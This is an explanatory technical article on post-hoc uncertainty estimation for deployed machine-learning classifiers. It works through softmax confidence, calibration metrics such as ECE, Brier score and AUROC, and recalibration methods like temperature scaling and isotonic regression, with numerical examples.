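# Post-hoc uncertainty estimation for deployed machine-learning models: what the methods use, what they guarantee and where they fail

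## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what makes a method post-hoc?

An uncertainty estimate is a number, set or interval that accompanies a model's prediction and shows how far a user can rely on it. Examples are a 70% chance of rain and the margin of error on a blood test result. Many machine-learning models give predictions with no such estimate, or with one that nobody has checked. Post-hoc methods add an estimate to a model after its ordinary training is over, or correct the existing one, without retraining the model from scratch. They belong to uncertainty quantification, a field where statistics and machine learning overlap.

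### What a classifier outputs

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for every class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

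pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier picks the first class with a confidence of 0.84.

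These probabilities yield simple uncertainty estimates, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists two common ones. The first is one minus the confidence, which is 0.16 here. The second is the entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Here it is 0.52 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

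Softmax discards the overall level of the logits and uses only the differences between them, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. It also divides all the probability among the listed classes, leaving nothing for "none of these". *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) describes a network trained on images of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The probabilities for cat and dog still sum to one, and one of them may be high. The bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one of a kind that the training data did not contain.

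A softmax probability is not guaranteed to be accurate, even on familiar inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call it a heuristic notion of uncertainty. Training pushes the softmax outputs towards the true class probabilities, but an overfitted network's outputs can be far from them. Regression models, which predict a quantity such as a price or an angle, often output only that quantity. An uncertainty estimate for these models is usually a standard deviation or an interval.

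### Why the answer alone is not enough

An uncertainty estimate matters when a prediction leads to action. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. In automated diagnosis, a low-confidence case should go to a doctor. Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its uncertainty is low enough, and referring or declining the other cases.

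Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, adds that a decision requires more than a prediction, because the model has no information about the consequences of a mistake. Given a 20% chance of rain, a couple planning an outdoor wedding may well hire a tent, while someone going for a stroll can ignore the forecast. Henning also describes a road that splits in two, with a middle lane that leads straight into the divider. About half the drivers in that lane steer left and half steer right. If a model is trained to keep its average squared error low and must output one steering angle, it will output an angle close to the mean, which is straight ahead. A distribution over angles would have shown two good options with a very bad one between them.

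### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a person who measures a table several times with a ruler. The readings differ slightly because the markings never line up perfectly with the table's edge. Under some assumptions about the errors, averaging the readings may give a better estimate of the length, but it does not make new readings less noisy.

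Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. For example, a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat works tolerably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would help.

An organisation can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting and labelling more examples of the kind that cause trouble, but aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better measurement or a person who can get one. Henning mentions an inspection camera that cannot tell dust from an impurity at its fixed angle. More labels would not help that model, but a worker can pick up the part and turn it over.

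A single list of class probabilities does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two models fit the training data equally well. If both give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for some input, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, and the case is a toss-up under either model. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is the same, but the training data do not determine which model is right. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, uses the term second-order for representations that keep this spread between models, such as a distribution over possible probability lists. An ordinary softmax output is first-order and does not include the spread.

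The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss looks aleatoric if we ignore how the coin is thrown, because no prediction can then beat even odds. Henning points out that once the throw is measured, the outcome follows from mechanics, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because learning the mechanics would remove it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) goes further and treats the distinction as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. This is a reason for some caution about any method that reports the two as separate numbers.

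### Calibration sets, exchangeability and distribution shift

Judging a model's probabilities requires comparing them with correct answers. The training examples are poorly suited to this because training has already fitted the model to them. Many post-hoc methods therefore use a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a moderate number, such as 500 images with their correct classes. A hospital that buys a scan classifier could make such a set by having its radiologists label 500 of its recent scans.

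The comparison is informative about future cases only if those cases resemble the calibration cases. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. If the hospital shuffles 501 scans, labels the first 500 and treats the last as new, the condition holds because each scan was equally likely to come last. Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker requirement because exchangeable cases can be dependent. When cards are dealt from a shuffled pack, for example, an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, yet every order of the same cards is equally probable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, identify exchangeability as the fundamental property that conformal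 prediction requires.

Exchangeability is easy to lose. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Benchmark creators may pick hard items by hand, so that the calibration cases differ systematically from those in use. Or an adversary may choose the new queries after seeing the calibration set, so exchangeability fails by design.

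The more common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that plants look very different after rain than after a drought. For a plant classifier trained on data from a wet spring, the data would therefore shift in a dry August, even if the species were the same. Distribution shift can occur without new classes, and an OOD input such as the bird is the more extreme case.

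### Which methods count as post-hoc

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty methods for language models by how much training they involve. In this scheme, post-hoc methods leave all of the model's parameters unchanged, fine-tuning methods update a limited number of parameters, often in small added modules, and full-training methods train most or all of a model, or several models. Most of the literature, including Hofman and colleagues, uses "post-hoc" a little more loosely, applying it also to calibration methods that fit a function to map the model's probabilities to corrected ones. These methods still leave the underlying network fixed, which is what matters to whoever operates it.

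Post-hoc methods are attractive partly because they cost less and partly because the alternatives may be impossible to use. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) observes that adding uncertainty estimates to existing models often requires costly retraining, or access to parameters and internal representations that practitioners frequently lack. An organisation may also have validated a model's answers and want to keep them unchanged, which not every post-hoc method does. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) warn that many strong uncertainty methods may alter a frozen network's predictions, and they designed their own method to preserve them.

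Several well-known methods are borderline cases or are not post-hoc. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that a developer trains separately from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, which is why post-hoc methods are so often compared with them, but someone who has one finished network must train the other four to make an ensemble.

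Evidential networks also need their own training. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities, rather than a single list, and learning to do this requires a special loss function. However, Gillis and Trappenberg mention add-on models that give an already trained network evidential outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout is the hardest method to classify. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it active in use, runs the same input many times and takes the variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. A network trained with dropout needs no further training for this, but Ou and colleagues list the method under full training because the network must already have dropout.

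Some researchers have tried to use dropout for uncertainty estimation in networks trained without it. Earlier work had found that the best dropout rate in use is the rate from training, but these networks have no such rate. Loquercio and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019), proposed fitting the rate after training. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, then found that high rates damaged such a network's predictions, while very low rates made the predictions vary far too little to match its actual errors. Their remedy is to keep the rate low and multiply the variance by a constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on held-out data. On eight standard regression data sets, the results favoured this injected dropout over dropout present from the start. However,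 the networks were small, and training with dropout seems to have made them underfit, which biases the comparison towards injected dropout. Ledda and colleagues tested no classifiers. Dropout in use is therefore straightforwardly post-hoc for networks trained with it, but there is less evidence that it works for others.

### The evidence a post-hoc method can use

A post-hoc method cannot change what the model learned, so it has to find signs of reliability in what already exists. The five main sources of these signs differ considerably in the access they require.

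| Evidence | Access to the model | Data needed | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on labelled held-out cases | Outputs only, usually logits or probabilities | A calibration set | Recalibration, conformal prediction |
| Curvature of the loss at the trained weights | Weights and gradients | Training data | Laplace approximation |
| Internal features compared with training data | Values from internal layers | Training data, or stored statistics of its features | Distance and density scores |
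| Answers to repeated or altered runs | Outputs only, if the input or the random sampling varies; the network itself, if its units or weights vary | None for the runs themselves | Altered copies of an input, dropout in use, several sampled answers |
| A language model's own statements about its confidence | Text output only | None | Stated confidence |

Labelled held-out cases show how often the model has been right when it gave outputs like the current one. This evidence is about groups of cases, and using it requires no access to the model's internals.

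The curvature of the training loss indicates how precisely the training data determine a network's weights. The loss measures how badly the network fits those data, and training searches for weights that make it low. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves away from its trained value, the data determine that weight precisely. If it barely rises, many other values would fit about as well, and predictions that depend on that weight are less certain. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. *Laplace Redux* (2021), by Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, shows how to do this for a network that is already trained, even a downloaded one. However, computing the curvature requires a pass over training data, which may not come with a downloaded network.

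Internal features let a method compare a new input directly with the training set. Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers for the input, called its feature vector, and a method can check whether similar vectors occurred in training. Bergna and colleagues, for example, store internal values from the training data to make this comparison. Repeated runs test whether the model's answer is stable. If a slightly cropped image or a second sample from a language model gives a different answer, the first answer is less trustworthy.

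For commercial language models, the choice of method often depends on what the customer can access. Ou and colleagues class a method as black-box if it needs only the generated responses, and as white-box if it needs anything more, including the probabilities of individual tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds its text). A customer who receives only text can sample several answers, ask for a stated confidence or check past answers against known correct ones. Black-box methods work with more systems but, according to Ou and colleagues, usually give coarser estimates. The sources can also be combined, since conformal prediction can take a score from any of the other four and use labelled cases to set the cut-off.

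### Two images with the same logits

We can compare these sources using a three-class image classifier that computes the logits from earlier, 3, 1 and 0, for two images. Both images get probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence, even though image A resembles the training data and image B does not.

This can happen without any fault in the classifier. A network's last layer typically maps a feature vector of hundreds of numbers to one logit per class, so many different vectors produce the same three logits. Images A and B can therefore have very different internal features but identical logits. Any method that uses only an image's logits must treat A and B alike, however many labelled cases were used to set it up. A and B will be the test pair for each method from here on.

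## How is the quality of an uncertainty estimate measured?

When a doctor checks a classifier's answer for one scan, the answer is either correct or incorrect, which isn't enough to tell whether a confidence of 0.84 was right. Developers therefore judge uncertainty estimates over many labelled cases, called a test set, which they keep separate from the training data and the calibration set.

A good uncertainty estimate meets three requirements. Stated probabilities should match frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Wrong answers should get lower confidence than right ones. If the method outputs sets or intervals, they should contain the correct answer at the stated rate without being too large to be useful. A method can meet one requirement and fail another, so each needs its own measures.

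One example can illustrate most of these measures. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, its accuracy is 74%.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a developer sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

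ECE = Σ (|Bᵢ| / n) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)|

In the example, the answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and the answers at 0.6 are right 65% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE does not show that the classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. For risk-averse uses, Valdenegro-Toro suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here).

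The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04. The model has not changed, but its overconfidence and underconfidence now partly cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) includes a proof that, with unlimited data, binning can make miscalibration look smaller but never larger.

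Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated when data are limited. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.8. It will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy will be about 0.10 by chance alone. With 1,000 predictions, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE uses absolute gaps, so these chance differences don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model usually gets a positive ECE. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), this bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

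The chance effect also tends to be smaller for more accurate models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers from one family and found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones had higher or lower ECE. A small difference in ECE between two models of different accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

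Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured how accurate estimates of calibration error are. A real classifier's true calibration error is unknown, so they took 176 two-class classifiers, modelled how often the outcome occurred at each stated probability, and drew new labels from that model. This gave them an exact true error for every classifier, with a median of 0.012. Most estimators that use the same test points for fitting and evaluation, as binned ECE does, were too high in 69% to 98% of the draws. The paper's own estimator, V-ECE, doesn't use bins. It fits a correction to the probabilities on part of the test data and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average, its estimate is no higher than the true error. V-ECE was far more accurate than the existing alternative for more than two classes, but for two classes ECE with equally filled bins was about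 as accurate. Binning is therefore still defensible for two-class problems with test sets like these, which had about 900 to 10,000 cases.

### Perfect calibration without information

However the bins are chosen, ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose the classifier keeps its 100 answers, 74 of them correct, but assigns a confidence of 0.74 to every one. The ECE is then zero, but the confidences can't help identify the 26 wrong answers.

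In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested a constant confidence on a widely used image classifier and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 images and stated it as the confidence for each of the other 40,000. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method. Accuracy stayed at 85%. The log loss, however, rose from 0.65 to 1.45 with the constant and fell to 0.57 with temperature scaling. Anyone who looked only at ECE and accuracy would have picked the constant, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report mainly or only those two kinds of measure.

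### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are scoring rules, which penalize each prediction according to its probabilities and the true answer. Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the sum over all classes of (pₖ − yₖ)², where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Image A has probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first class is correct, the log loss is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04. If the second class is correct, they are about 2.2 and 1.5.

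Both rules are strictly proper, which means that the expected penalty is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster states q. With a squared penalty on q, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating 0.7. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises that penalty equally. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and the outcome would not be proper. Its expected value, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, falls as q rises, so the forecaster would do best by stating that rain is certain.

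The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, two recalibration methods had infinite log loss because they could give a class a probability of zero.

A proper score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses a decomposition from weather forecasting to separate them:

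Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For the 100 predictions, we score only the stated probability that each answer is right. Uncertainty is the score for always stating 0.74, which is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probability and accuracy, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall 74%, 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.005. The classifier's score is 0.192 + 0.007 − 0.005 = 0.194, slightly worse than the constant's. If it stated 0.80 and 0.65 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its discrimination would stay the same, its miscalibration would fall to zero and it would score 0.187. A single proper score can rank an uninformative constant above a method that needs only a simple correction, which is a good reason to report the components too.

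The Brier score of a constant estimate also changes with the model's accuracy. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, always stating the overall success rate q gives a score of q(1 − q). This is 0.19 for a model that is right 74% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time, so Brier scores from different data sets are hard to compare.

Resin used the decomposition to re-examine a recalibration method that had achieved the lowest calibration error in an earlier paper. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration of seven classifiers by more than 90% on average. It also removed most of their discrimination, more than doubled the Brier score and reduced accuracy from 78% to 48%.

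### Ranking errors: AUROC and risk curves

To refer doubtful cases to a person, a system needs to rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random or constant score gives 0.5.

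The example's 74 right and 26 wrong answers make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs, and 940 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 470) / 1,924 = 0.59, which is a weak ranking. Researchers also use AUROC for OOD detection, where each pair has one familiar and one unfamiliar input.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so replacing scores of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.52 and 0.51 would not change it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that AUROC also doesn't measure the model's error rate. A model with 1% errors and one with 26% errors can have the same AUROC.

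A risk curve depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the cases. The developer sorts the cases by confidence, lets the model answer only those with the highest confidence, and plots the error rate among those answers against the answer rate. (Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which means something else for prediction sets.) In the example, answering only the 60 most confident cases gives an error rate of 20%, against 26% for answering everything. Refusing cases at random would give a flat line at 26%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random refusal as its baseline. It also reports the answer rate a method achieves at a chosen error rate, which is often more useful to an operator with a fixed safety target.

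Researchers often compare methods over all answer rates using the area under the risk curve. Traub and colleagues object that this gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100%, and that one error still raises it noticeably while the number of answers is small. In one of their comparisons, a method with higher accuracy and a better ranking had a worse area for this reason, and the images it got wrong with high confidence were ambiguous or mislabeled.

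Their alternative divides wrong answers by all cases, including those the model declined. In the example, the model answers 60 of 100 cases and gets 12 wrong, so the figure is 12%. Averaging this figure over all answer rates gives a measure that always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six data sets. The error rate among answered cases is still the right figure for a patient whose scan the model gave an answer for.

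### Coverage and size of prediction sets

For a method that outputs a set of classes or an interval, the basic measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a set that lists every class always contains the true answer. Researchers therefore also report the average number of classes in a set or the average width of an interval, and at equal coverage they prefer smaller sets and narrower intervals.

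Conformal prediction sets its cut-off to reach a chosen coverage. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, argues that when conformal prediction's assumptions hold, coverage can miss the target only because of chance or a programming mistake, so set size distinguishes the methods. With 500 test cases, a method whose true coverage is 90% will usually have a measured coverage between 87% and 93%. Set sizes are also hard to compare across papers, because a more accurate underlying model gives smaller sets whatever the method.

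Average coverage can hide a group with much lower coverage. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a group with 94% coverage and 10% to a group with 54%. Overall coverage is 90%, but worst-group coverage is 54%. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) review measures of this kind in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* and warn that they need many cases per group. If 20 groups of 20 patients all have a true coverage of 90%, at least one group will more likely than not have an observed coverage of 75% or less.

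Braun and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict, from the input, whether the prediction set will contain the truth. If coverage were 90% for every kind of input, no such classifier could be expected to beat a constant prediction of 90% on new cases under a proper scoring rule. A clear improvement over the constant is therefore evidence that coverage varies, and the test doesn't require defining groups of inputs in advance. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence that coverage is uniform, because the second classifier may be poor.

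### Which measure fits which use

Measures can disagree because a method can change one property without changing another. Raising or lowering confidences while preserving their order can alter the ECE substantially, but it has no effect on AUROC or the risk curve. Giving every prediction a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy yields an ideal ECE but doesn't rank the predictions.

Which property matters more depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are in a particular use. Minderer and colleagues compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a fixed penalty to each abstention and a larger one to each error. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. The best uncertainty score also depends on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty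 Quantification for Machine Learning*, computed different scores from the same predictions and found that one did best at selective prediction and another at OOD detection.

| Use of the estimate | Suitable measures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the probability of an outcome against its cost | Log loss or Brier score, with calibration error beside it | Whether a low-confidence case is unfamiliar or merely ambiguous |
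| Referring doubtful cases to a person | Error rate at the planned answer rate, or answer rate at the highest acceptable error rate | Whether the stated probabilities are correct |
| Comparing confidence scores for one fixed model | AUROC for right against wrong answers | The model's accuracy and the stated probabilities |
| Flagging unfamiliar inputs | AUROC for familiar against OOD inputs | Errors on familiar inputs |
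| Giving a person a shortlist or a range | Coverage, average size and worst-group coverage | Differences within the chosen groups |

All of these measures are computed on a particular test set. If that set contains only images like A, a classifier can score well on every measure that applies and still be badly overconfident on images like B. Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under distribution shift, and recommend using several measures and also testing on shifted data.

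## What can labelled examples correct in a model's stated confidence?

Recalibration is the most direct use of labelled examples. A developer uses a calibration set to fit a recalibration map, a function that corrects the model's stated probabilities.

The 100 predictions from the previous section can serve as a small calibration set. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 were right 80% of the time and those at 0.6 were right 65% of the time, so a good map from stated to corrected confidence should lower 0.9 and raise 0.6. The main methods differ in how flexible this map is.

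### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, applies to problems with two outcomes, here "right" and "wrong". It takes the logit z of the stated probability p, which for two outcomes is log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies it by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The developer chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. For the 100 predictions, a is about 0.43 and b about 0.45, and the map turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.6 into 0.65. The fit is exact because two parameters can always match two groups. With hundreds of different confidence values, two parameters can fit only the general trend. Platt scaling therefore seldom overfits, but it can't correct errors with a more complicated pattern.

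Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature T, and works with any number of classes. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. To choose T, the developer minimizes the average log loss over the m calibration cases,

L(T) = −(1/m) × Σᵢ log pᵢ(T)

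where pᵢ(T) is the probability that the correct class of case i receives at temperature T. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Images A and B have the same logits, so both get these new probabilities.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can't correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others at the same time. If we apply it to the 100 predictions, again with the outcomes "right" and "wrong", the best temperature is about 1.5. This lowers 0.9 to 0.81, which is close to that group's accuracy, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, although 65% of those answers were correct. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04, even though the underconfident group's calibration gets worse.

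Fitting a temperature takes little labelled data because it is a single parameter. *The Verification Tax* (2026) reports that it takes about a twentieth of the data needed to estimate the ECE without assuming any particular pattern of miscalibration. A developer may therefore have enough labelled cases to fit a temperature but too few to check how well calibrated the result is.

### The mathematics of temperature scaling

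Temperature scaling is older than modern neural networks. The statistician David Cox used the same formula in 1958 to test whether two-outcome forecasts were calibrated, according to Mattei and Loureiro's *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). They also prove several basic properties of temperature scaling.

The log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the best temperature. At that temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the model's probabilities, which is the loss we would expect if those probabilities were correct. Before scaling, an overconfident model has a higher average loss than its average entropy, so it needs a temperature above 1.

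Temperature scaling fails if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Lowering the temperature T then always reduces the loss, so the best T is zero and every confidence becomes 1. A model that is right 99% of the time makes no mistakes in 100 cases about 37% of the time, so this can easily happen with a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a small penalty to the fit, but the first remedy also prevents any correction of an underconfident model.

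Temperature scaling never changes the chosen class, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Mattei and Loureiro show that the only other linear maps with this property scale the logits in the same way and add the same amount to each, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Any more flexible map that preserves the model's answers must therefore be nonlinear.

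The method also works when a supplier provides probabilities but no logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, this means taking the square roots of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and rescaling them to sum to one.

A higher temperature always raises the entropy of an individual prediction, but it can move the average probability of a class over many inputs in either direction. A hospital that adds up probabilities to forecast how many patients have a disease should therefore check the total separately. Platt scaling helps here because fitting its intercept b makes the average probability match the observed frequency on the calibration set.

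### Can temperature change which inputs look most certain?

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and scaling divides every gap by the same positive number.

With three or more classes, the order can change. Take one input with logits (2, 0, 0) and another with (2.2, 1, −10). At T = 1 their confidences are 0.79 and 0.77, so the first looks more certain. At T = 2 they are 0.58 and 0.64, and the second does. The general formula in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows why:

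confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − z_max) / T))

The sum runs over all classes except the chosen one, and z_max is the chosen class's logit. The first input has two competing classes with logits far below z_max, and both gain a good deal of probability as T rises. The second has one competing class with a logit close to z_max and another whose probability remains negligible. The same paper concludes that such swaps affect too few inputs to help selective prediction much. Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to help a developer improve which cases a model refers to a doctor.

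### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of that bin's answers that were right. For the 100 predictions, two bins give 0.80 and 0.65. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the map from stated to corrected confidence, but it fits one parameter per bin and overfits when bins contain few cases. In a bin with 40 cases and a true accuracy of 65%, the observed share has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points.

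Binning also discards information, because all inputs in one bin get the same confidence and can no longer be ranked against each other. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that histogram binning lowered AUROC because it left perhaps ten different confidence values. Isotonic regression had the best AUROC of the methods compared.

Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data. It fits the step function with the lowest squared error among those that never fall as confidence rises. The usual algorithm begins with one step per confidence value and merges neighbouring steps whenever the one at lower confidence has the higher accuracy. For example, if answers at 0.6 confidence were right 65% of the time and an equal number at 0.7 were right 55%, both groups would get 0.60.

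Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because its fitted function can have as many steps as there are calibration cases. It is least reliable for the lowest and highest scores. If none of the lowest-scoring calibration cases belongs to a class, the function gives that class a probability of zero for every input that scores in the same range. If one of those inputs later turns out to belong to the class, the log loss is infinite.

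### More classes and more parameters

Binning and isotonic regression handle only two outcomes, so with more than two classes developers usually fit one map per class, treating all other classes as a single outcome, and rescale the results to sum to one. This can change which class the model predicts. Vector scaling and matrix scaling instead extend Platt scaling to all classes at once. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant.

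| Map | Parameters | Can the chosen class change? | When it overfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | No errors, or very few, in the calibration set |
| Platt scaling | 2, for two classes | Yes | Very small calibration sets |
| Vector scaling | 2K | Yes | Few cases per class |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | Yes | Many classes, unless a penalty restrains it |
| Histogram binning | One per bin, for each map | Yes | Bins with few cases |
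| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data support | Yes, with one map per class | Few cases, especially at the ends of the scale |

For 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that such maps can still beat temperature scaling if the fit includes suitable penalties on the parameters. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) then tested this claim in a far larger comparison, *CalArena*, which applied dozens of maps to almost 2,000 combinations of a model and a data set, mostly with tabular data but also with images. They ranked the maps by how much each improved the Brier score.

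On problems with more than two classes, ordinary matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling. Structured matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters but uses penalties that depend on the number of cases and classes, ranked first on average. Smooth maps did better than maps with steps, and the binning methods often made the Brier score worse than no recalibration. The binning methods scored well on ECE, which Berta and colleagues attribute to ECE using bins itself and not detecting lost discrimination.

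The benefit of recalibration also varied with the type of model, and was clear for image classifiers. For older types of model on tabular data with two classes, even the best recalibration map beat the alternatives only about 60% of the time, and leaving the probabilities unchanged beat them about 50% of the time.

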